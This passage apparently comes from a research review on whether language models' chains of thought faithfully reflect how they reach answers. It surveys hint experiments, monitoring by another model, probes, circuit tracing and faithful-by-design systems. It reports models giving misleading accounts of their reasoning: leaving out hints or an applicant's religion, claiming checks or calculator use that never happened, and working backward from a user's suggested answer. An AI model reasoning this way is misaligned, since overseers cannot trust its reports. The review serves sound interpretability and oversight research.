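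The researchers asked 15 models 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. Even a model that knew nothing about rivers would sometimes contradict itself, so they looked for a consistent lean. They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% across all questions of that type, and it had to do worse on the version where that lean favoured the wrong answer.

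GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of flagged pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Raising that budget to 64,000 tokens slightly increased the share. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information with the small budget but invented reasons for a yes or a no with the large one.

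The lowest rates are too small to rank models by. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded pairs where both answers could reasonably be the same, and improving that filter lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous.

A contradiction also has more than one possible explanation. A model may lean towards "no" and then write an argument for it, which the researchers call implicit post-hoc rationalization. Or the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, so that it gives a film different release dates in the two versions. In that case the written comparison may have produced the answer, using a wrong date. Across the models with enough flagged pairs to analyse, a median of 18% of those pairs showed a change of argument with no change in the facts, which differences in recall can't explain. In a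 median of 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model selected facts to suit its answer in these pairs too, but say they have not established whether the facts or the answer came first.

The researchers also looked for bad steps in solutions that reached the correct answer to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which *n* there are positive whole numbers satisfying 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ*, and the answer is *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* from 2 upwards, but no such examination appears in the text. The model had probably guessed or remembered the answer. When asked to judge that step in a new conversation, it classified the step as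 invalid.

Models' decisions about people can also depend on factors their reasoning doesn't mention. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had one language model suggest features that might affect a decision and write pairs of applications that differed in only one of them. They then gave the pairs to seven models. In one pair, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. Its reasoning treated the applicant's debt as disqualifying in one response and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

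The 12.4% is harder to interpret because the model decided each version only once. Some flips were presumably chance, and in those cases the reasoning was right not to cite religion. The 3.7-point difference in approval rates is better evidence that religion affected decisions, because chance flips should go both ways about equally often. But a difference across thousands of applications doesn't show which individual decisions religion changed.

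### What an omitted hint means

The hint results have made many researchers distrust chains of thought in general, but some think the distrust goes too far. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who argued in 2024 that the results matter less for AI safety than people suppose. The argument is that other ways of explaining a network have similar faithfulness problems and give less expressive explanations than a chain of thought.

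Hint tests rest on the assumption that the question leads to the written reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer, with everything that matters passing through the text. This path is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. A chain of thought written after the answer was settled can still accurately describe how the model reached it, and an answer can depend on the text in ways the words don't describe. People also leave influences out of their explanations, and nobody expects a judge or a doctor to list every one.

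This shows that an omission alone is weak evidence of a false account. But the reasoning should still mention a hint that changed the answer from A to B. Barez and colleagues require a faithful text to include all the critical causes, and such a hint is clearly one of them.

A chain that leaves out the hint can still be part of how the hint works. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tests this by separating two routes. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning written for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with a hint and the reasoning written for that. With *p* as the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

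direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but using the reasoning written with the hint present raises it from 10% to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points that can only come through the text. In the real experiments, when the hint was a professor's opinion, three small models showed an indirect effect on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

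Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced sentence by sentence how a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. They chose 40 chains in which a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They pasted the first sentence after the same question without the hint, had the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The word "wait", which often comes before a correction, was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. In what the researchers call "nudged reasoning", the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check, and the resulting text then leads to the answer.

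In such a case, the text is part of the computation but omits the hint that shaped it. A reader who follows the argument learns how the last part of the process went but can't tell that the model would have written a different argument without the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also claim that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. They generated many chains for each question and found that the chance of at least one mentioning the hint rose with the number of attempts, to close to 90% with 16 attempts for a small Gemma model given the professor's opinion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that left the hint out of 87% of its chains would still mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts 89% of the time. Their automatic judge was also poor at spotting mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, although the comparisons with other faithfulness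 tests held up when they kept only chains that contained no hint words.

Some texts are false as well as incomplete. The claim of a "careful examination" describes work that the solution doesn't contain. Barez and colleagues go further and class reasoning that omits an influential hint as "actively misleading", but reasoning that omits a memorized shortcut as "lossy, not false". This distinction seems too simple for hints, which can influence an answer in different ways. The statement "I chose fish because of the evidence" misstates the cause if the hint settled the answer beforehand. It is partly true if the hint only steered which evidence the model wrote down and the model then relied on that evidence. The acknowledgement rate can't distinguish these cases, because the reasoning omits the hint in both.

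A model's reasoning may also omit a hint because the model can use it without writing out any steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this explanation in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that had whole-number answers and that the models had consistently failed to solve, so a correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plainly stated answer to small puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

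METR measured how often each model could work out each clue without writing out any reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioned using it. All the clues METR took from Anthropic's tests were so easy that the models needed no written steps. Anthropic had acknowledged that its tasks might not be hard enough to require a chain of thought.

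METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. Suppose a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This reasoning passes METR's test because it includes the steps, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. The models were unreliable on the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were complex. The arithmetic had to appear in the text, as the argument from limited serial computation predicts, but the model could still leave out where the numbers came from.

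The written reasoning was still enough to show that a model had used a clue. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solution was genuine. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. Its detection rate was about 99% even for the easiest clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention. An answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if the reasoning doesn't adequately derive it, even when no clue is mentioned.

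These figures come from favourable conditions. Without special prompting, the models often ignored the clues, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR therefore wrote an unnatural prompt that made the models use the clues reliably, and it notes that this may have made mentions more common. The detector also had an easier task than an auditor of loan decisions would, because a missing derivation is easy to notice in a mathematics problem, while a rejection that cites the applicant's debt looks complete whether or not religion affected it.

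## Measurements of internal states while the model writes

A model's text can't show whether an unmentioned hint settled the answer before the model wrote its reasoning or shaped the answer through that reasoning, but its hidden states may.

Researchers mostly study hidden states with probes, steering and circuit tracing. To build a probe, they record hidden states while a model works through several hundred questions, train a simple classifier to predict the model's eventual answers from those states, and test it on new questions. To steer a model, they add a chosen pattern of numbers to its hidden states during a run and see whether the output changes. To trace a circuit, they build a more readable approximation of the network and map how its parts influence one another to produce a particular output.

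### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their approximation of the model contained 30 million features, units that often respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another. They then suppressed or swapped some of these features in the real model to check whether the graph predicted the effects.

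For 36 + 59, the sum that Barez and colleagues cite, the graph contained two parallel routes. In the approximate route, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which handles only the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate an entry in a memorized addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The routes then combine to give 95, a number near 92 that ends in 5.

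The network also uses the table entry for 6 + 9 in text that doesn't look like a sum. When a text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helps predict the year of publication, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic rather than merely accompanying it.

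When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation justifies the answer and is right that 6 and 9 matter, but the traced routes include no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens. The model's explanations needn't match how it adds because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add through a different process.

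### Three chains of thought

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which the model wrote its steps before the answer.

When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model worked from the square root of 64, and the graph showed the calculation that its text described. A harder problem required cos(23423), which the model can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making something up without caring whether it is true.

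They then gave it the cosine problem again, with a user who claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. But the graph showed it working backward from the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which the model presented as the cosine. Suppressing these features in the real model made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the written steps changed to arrive at the new number. In the square root problem, the model computed 8 whatever the user suggested.

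Editing the text wouldn't have revealed the backwards step in the cosine case, because if someone had changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have written 3, as the argument implies.

All three are constructed examples, and the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all, because their method doesn't trace what caused the network's attention patterns.

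### When the answer becomes readable

Tracing one prompt can take an hour or two, so studies of long chains of thought mostly use probes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. Their probe uses the hidden states so far. Forced answering works like Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text so far and judges whether the model has indicated an answer. If the probe and forced answering predict the final answer well before the monitor does, the model had an answer before indicating it in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

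The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, where most questions require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates.

The researchers scored the difference in how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the text grew. A score of 0 means they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning seems to have been partly performative even on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions.

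Probe accuracy also varied with model size. On MMLU, the probe for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model (1.5 billion parameters) started near chance, and its accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The probe for the full model (671 billion parameters) was accurate almost immediately.

"Performative" is a strong word for some of this. A student who strongly suspects the answer is B may still go through the other options before saying so, without writing anything false. But one of the paper's examples looks like a performance. Asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went over the four options three times. From the first step, the probe put more than 90% on the eventual answer, and that figure never changed.

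### Backtracking and stopping early

In a contrasting example, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. At first the probe predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered each choice. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both its written conclusion and the probe's prediction changed.

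Boppana and colleagues checked whether such turning points generally accompany real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained 2.0 turning points (reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracks) per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The difference is clear but much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

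The researchers couldn't establish whether the words or the hidden states change first. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as in other stretches, which suggests that the text reflected a change that had already happened. For GPT-OSS-120B, the order was reversed. The results also shifted a lot when the researchers changed the window length or the size of jump they counted.

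A system can also use the probe to decide when the model should stop writing. Stopping once the probe's confidence was high enough, and using its prediction as the answer, saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The saving depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. For DeepSeek-R1, settings that kept 97% of the original accuracy saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond. The skipped tokens were mostly unnecessary for the answer, but this doesn't show that the earlier tokens were unnecessary too.

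Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The models typically made temporary guesses, then switched to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping at the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

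### Answers decoded before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers already present before the first word of reasoning. They gave five non-reasoning models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, simple logic, acceptable behaviour and sport.

Their probe is very simple. They recorded the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and computed

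*w* = (average state before a "yes" answer) − (average state before a "no" answer)

The more closely a new state aligns with *w*, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probe's score below is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with dots, or with an edited version that implied the wrong answer, and counted how often the model's answer changed. The ranges cover the five models.

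| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning, in points | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69 to 0.88 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

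On most tasks, the model's answer was largely predictable before it had written anything. Scores were lower on logic, and Cox and colleagues conclude from this that models work out those answers while writing. The dots test fits this conclusion less well, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probe score of only 0.69 on logic, yet replacing its reasoning with dots changed none of the 50 answers tested. The model may have held the answer in a form that this probe can't detect, or worked it out in the few passes after the dots.

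The anachronism results show that a model can form an answer early and still change it. The probe predicted the early answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their own reasoning to keep it, but a misleading argument overturned it more than half the time. The text may therefore still determine whether the model keeps its first answer in an ordinary run.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of *w* to the hidden state at every token the model wrote. This changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than adding a random pattern of the same size did, and the contrast was greatest in the largest models. (Random patterns also changed many answers, because a model too disrupted to reason falls back on guessing and guesses wrong half the time.)

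The reasoning written under steering went wrong in several ways. In what the paper calls confabulation, the model invented a premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. For example, one model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In hallucination, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them.

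Hallucination was more common than confabulation, which gets the most attention in the paper. In a random sample of 200 classifications that the researchers rechecked, the original labels were 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and 5 cases of sound reasoning. The language model that assigned these labels gave the same label on the second attempt 81.5% of the time. Hallucinations became more common as the steering got stronger, so much of this text probably reflects damage to the model rather than an attempt to justify a fixed answer.

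Another weakness, which Cox and colleagues acknowledge, is that the steering was still active when the model wrote the final answer. It could therefore have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" at that point without changing any earlier decision. In the confabulated cases, the invented premise may have caused the wrong answer, as expected under the text hypothesis. The non-entailments are better evidence of an influence on the answer that bypasses the text, because the stated premises counted against the answer the model gave.

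Results for reasoning models are mixed. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, the probe did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than random patterns. They suggest that reasoning models do more of the computation in their written steps. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often rationalized the reversal in its text. Deciding whether to use a tool may be easier to do in one pass than working out whether a conclusion follows from several premises.

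### Features shared by direct and reasoned answers

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into thousands of features, only some of which are active at once, so researchers can compare two runs without choosing in advance what to look for.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, gave five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters the same questions twice, once to answer directly and once to answer after a chain of thought. They kept the questions on which both runs gave the same answer and identified the features active at the answer in both. Then they removed these shared features from the direct run and measured

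Δ*p* = *p*(answer) − *p*(answer with the shared features removed)

Removing the features shared by the two runs had nearly as much effect as removing an equal number of the most strongly active features, while removing random unshared features had almost none. The effect of removing shared features usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers and was generally stronger in the larger model within a family. The amount of overlap alone predicted the effect poorly, since high overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% over the baseline. Some of the features that mattered most had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

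The paper treats a high Δ*p* as a sign of faithfulness, but this seems too generous. If a model ignored its written reasoning and reached the answer the same way with or without it, the two runs would share nearly all their features and Δ*p* would still be high. The experiment does support the claim that direct and reasoned answers, when they agree, depend on much the same internal features at the end, but it doesn't show how the reasoned run reached its answer.

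In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved features between runs instead of removing them. They gave school mathematics problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, either alone or after three examples with worked solutions. Copying features from the runs with examples into the runs without them made the right answer more probable in the larger model. In the smaller model, copying them had no reliable benefit and often did harm. Random sets of features often worked better in the larger model than the features that differed most between the runs, so the useful information seems to be widely spread.

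Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models, but their measurements don't support a conclusion that broad. They took hidden states from the second layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps of its own, so they measured how worked examples prepare the model to answer. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards.

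### Decodable, used and decided

A probe can predict a model's final answer for reasons other than an early decision. Just before the model writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information that produces that name, and the probe may detect that information instead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which a model considers several candidates. They trained separate probes to predict the candidate the model was about to name and its final answer, then applied both just before the model named a wrong candidate.

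In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, but one token before, it was right 85.7% of the time. At that last position it was mostly picking up the next word, so a researcher who tested only there might wrongly conclude that the model had already determined its answer.

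The pattern was different on MMLU. With a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and the kind of probe used in *Reasoning Theater*, the probe predicted the final answer much more accurately than the next option to be mentioned. Its accuracy on the final answer was well above the baseline even before the text had referred to any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just solving the questions itself. Han and colleagues can't say why the two settings differ, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed together. Their MMLU result makes it less likely that the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* were only upcoming words, but it doesn't establish when the model committed to its answer.

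A probe may read information that the network doesn't use, or doesn't use in that form. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied written addition in the open model Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read from the hidden states whether a column had received a carried 1. Dalton then tried to switch that carry on or off, using pairs of problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. In 64 test pairs, a method that learns which part of the hidden state to swap produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model. Replacing whole hidden states at chosen positions never produced it. The carry may be spread over many places, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong ones.

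Circuit tracing comes closer to showing what the network uses, but its graphs describe an approximation of the model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured a small fraction of the mechanisms. Whatever the approximation fails to reproduce appears in the graph as error terms that nobody can interpret. A step that appears in the graph and survives a test in the real model, such as 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, is therefore much better evidence than the absence of a calculation from the graph for the made-up cosine.

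### Where the hidden states carry the reasoning and where the text does

The hidden-state hypothesis is best supported for recall, quick judgements and short chains of inference. In one of the clearest cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate step for Texas in the hidden states. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the hidden state held an intermediate result that affected the answer as predicted. Their graph of the computation also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route wasn't the only one. If the model had first written "Dallas is in Texas", the sentence would have been true but probably not needed to reach the answer.

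The text hypothesis fits the measurements better when the answer takes longer to work out. DeepSeek-R1's answers to GPQA-Diamond questions became readable from its internal states at about the same rate as the text revealed them. After one written step, Garcia's small Qwen models could answer fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems that they eventually got right, and accuracy then rose gradually. Written steps that produce the answer would explain this timing, but so would hidden states that advance at the same pace as the text.

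Interventions on the text are more informative, and in Dalton's experiments they worked after interventions on the hidden states had failed. Dalton blocked the fully trained Olmo model from attending to two written lines, one that produced a carry and the next, which used it. The digit in the column that used the carry then changed more often than when Dalton blocked a random pair of lines. Blocking only the line that used the carry had little more effect than blocking a random line, perhaps because the model could recover the carry from the line before. Other digits sometimes changed too, so the lost carry can't account for the whole effect.

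Dalton also had three versions of the model, from successive stages of training, answer questions using one another's written reasoning. All three were more accurate with text from the fully trained version than with text from either earlier one. The improvement came from the text, since the models reading it hadn't changed, but they may have copied a result from it without repeating the calculation.

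## Systems built so that the stated steps produce the answer

It is hard to test whether a finished model uses its written steps. A designer can avoid this problem by giving the part of the system that produces the answer only the stated steps as input, so that it can't bypass them.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls reasoning stepwise if the answer depends only on the written step, and skip-step if it depends only on the question. If the model can't see the question when it produces the answer, only stepwise reasoning is possible.

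### From a word problem to a program

Suppose Rob needs 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce needs 40 minutes more than twice as long. How many minutes does Royce need? Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, show a language model getting this wrong with an ordinary chain of thought. It computed 2 × 2 + 40, mixing hours with minutes, turned this into 80 + 40 and answered 120. Under their method, the model didn't answer at all. It translated the question into a short program, in essence this one:

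```
rob = 2 * 60
royce = 2 * rob + 40
print(royce)
```

A Python interpreter then ran the program. The first line gives 120 and the second 280, which is correct. The interpreter never received the question, so the answer could come only from these lines. Changing the 40 to 50 changes the answer to 290.

Lyu and colleagues used the same two stages for other kinds of problem, with a different solver for each. They used a planning program to work out a household robot's actions from a stated goal, and a small set of rules about relatives to infer that a daughter's son is a grandson. The table compares accuracy on five of their ten tests. The first two columns show results for Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model, and the last shows later GPT-4 results from the blog DebugML.

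| Test | Codex, ordinary chain of thought | Codex with a solver | GPT-4 with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.3% | 72.3% | 95.0% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 42.1% | 47.2% | 73.6% |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% | 95.8% |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 48.5% | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions about facts) | 72.5% | 63.0% | 54.0% |

The solver guaranteed that the answer followed from the program, and it also made the answers more accurate. When Lyu and colleagues had Codex write the program and then state the result itself instead of running the solver, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points. Codex probably didn't already have most of the answers in its hidden states, so it can't have written most of the programs to rationalize them.

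The programs also contained English comments, which broke the question into parts and gave a reason for each line. The interpreter ignores comments, and nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code. A comment could read "double Rob's time" above a line that triples it. The guarantee that the stated steps produce the answer therefore covers only the code, while a user who can't program would read the comments. Removing the comments from the prompt made little difference to accuracy on three of the four tests where the researchers tried it, but greatly reduced accuracy on CLUTRR.

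### Selecting facts and drawing conclusions separately

A system without a solver can also restrict the input to each step. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) uses a language model in two stages. In the selection stage, the model receives the question and a list of facts and picks a few of the facts. In the inference stage, it receives only those facts, without the question, and draws one conclusion from them. The system adds the conclusion to the list and repeats both stages a fixed number of times. The last conclusion is the answer.

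In one puzzle, the question is what colour Greg is. The list includes the facts that Greg and Brian are lions and that Brian is white, along with irrelevant facts about other animals. The selection stage first picks the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and the inference stage concludes that lions are often white. The selection stage then picks this rule and the fact that Greg is a lion, and the inference stage concludes that Greg is white.

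When the model could write its selections freely, it often made up facts, so the researchers had it score the facts already on the list and take the most probable. This blocks invented premises, though the design still gives a weaker guarantee than an interpreter does. It controls what goes into each inference step, but the step itself is an opaque run of a neural network, which may draw on background knowledge or make a mistake.

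On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.75% with this method, 41.32% with an ordinary chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model 40 times larger scored 44.03% with a chain of thought. The direct score is misleadingly low, because the smaller model scored 57.31% when it only had to choose from listed answers.

Creswell and colleagues then trained separate models for selection and inference on one family of puzzles. The inference model was more than 99% accurate after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and was more than 80% accurate for most problem lengths. Its hardest task was the first selection in a long problem, where a good choice requires planning several steps ahead.

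### Answering the parts of a question in isolation

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a chat model split a question into subquestions and answer each one in a new conversation. To find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed, answers them with 1996 and 2004, and then answers the original question from those two dates.

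Isolating the subquestions should help with hints that the reasoning doesn't mention. If the user adds that they think the answer is "no", the conversation about when The Shins formed doesn't include that hint. The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate version in which the model wrote the subquestions and answers in one continuous text. They also ran a version of Lanham and colleagues' mistake test.

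| Average over four sets of questions | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions in one text made the answer depend much more on the text, but it also made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion. Only answering the subquestions in isolation reduced the suggestion's effect. This lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, leaving the method just 2.1 points more accurate than showing the model worked examples and having it answer without reasoning.

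With isolation, the suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. The model has access to the original question when it writes the subquestions and again when it combines the answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that, at that last stage, the model can ignore subanswers that don't support the answer it gives. They also saw cases where the subanswers supported more than one option and the model chose one without giving a reason.

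Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, closed this last gap by deleting the question before the model answers. Deleting it also removes the hidden states computed while reading it, so nothing reaches the answer except the written tokens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write text that works under this restriction, with the reward

*R* = ln *p*(answer | new text) − ln *p*₀(answer | old text)

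where *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ is the original model, and the old text is what the original model wrote for the same question. The reward is high when the new text makes the correct answer much more probable than before.

The trained model, which could no longer read the question, averaged 66.6% on five tests, compared with 70.2% for a version that still could. The restriction didn't lower accuracy on long additions (98.0% against 97.0%) but lowered it a lot on the MMLU exam questions (55.5% against 68.7%). Damaging the text the models had written lowered accuracy by an average of 8.9 points more in the restricted model than in the other version, so the restricted model depended more on what it had written.

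The model can still work out the answer while reading the question and then write an argument that leads to it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer. They think the problem matters little in practice, partly because hard problems need more computation than reading the question allows. That is plausible for a sum of fifteen numbers but less convincing for MMLU, where Han and colleagues found that a model's final answer is often readable early.

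### Executing steps and choosing them

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) divides this kind of problem-solving into planning, which turns the question into a formal specification, and execution, which derives the answer from it:

*plan* = choose(*question*)

*answer* = run(*plan*)

The designs above guarantee something about the second line. A neural network that reads the whole question still produces the first, and the plan doesn't show why the network chose it. Lyu and colleagues say that their translation stage "is still opaque".

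In the extreme case, a model asked for 47 × 36 could write the program `print(1692)`. The program would be a complete and faithful account of what the interpreter executed, but the model would have done all the multiplication in its hidden states.

Real programs can contain the same problem less obviously. One of Lyu and colleagues' programs decides whether an apple sinks in water by comparing two densities, 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water, and answers no. The comparison is guaranteed to produce the answer, but the model supplied the 0.75. A model that already leaned towards "no" could supply any figure below 1, and the program would look much the same. Similarly, a program might reject loan applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and an applicant's religion might have influenced the model's choice of 40%.

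Lyu and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct answers. On StrategyQA, the checkers judged only 66.7% of it fully correct, although some of their objections were mistaken. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning contained the false premise that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. With only two possible answers, a false premise will often lead to the right one by luck, so this case doesn't show that the model generated the premise to fit the answer.

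*Logic-LM* (2023), which also passes translated problems to solvers, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition confuses faithfulness with correctness. If the translation is wrong, the solver answers a different question from the one asked, but its answer still follows from the written program, and the program still accurately describes how the solver reached it.

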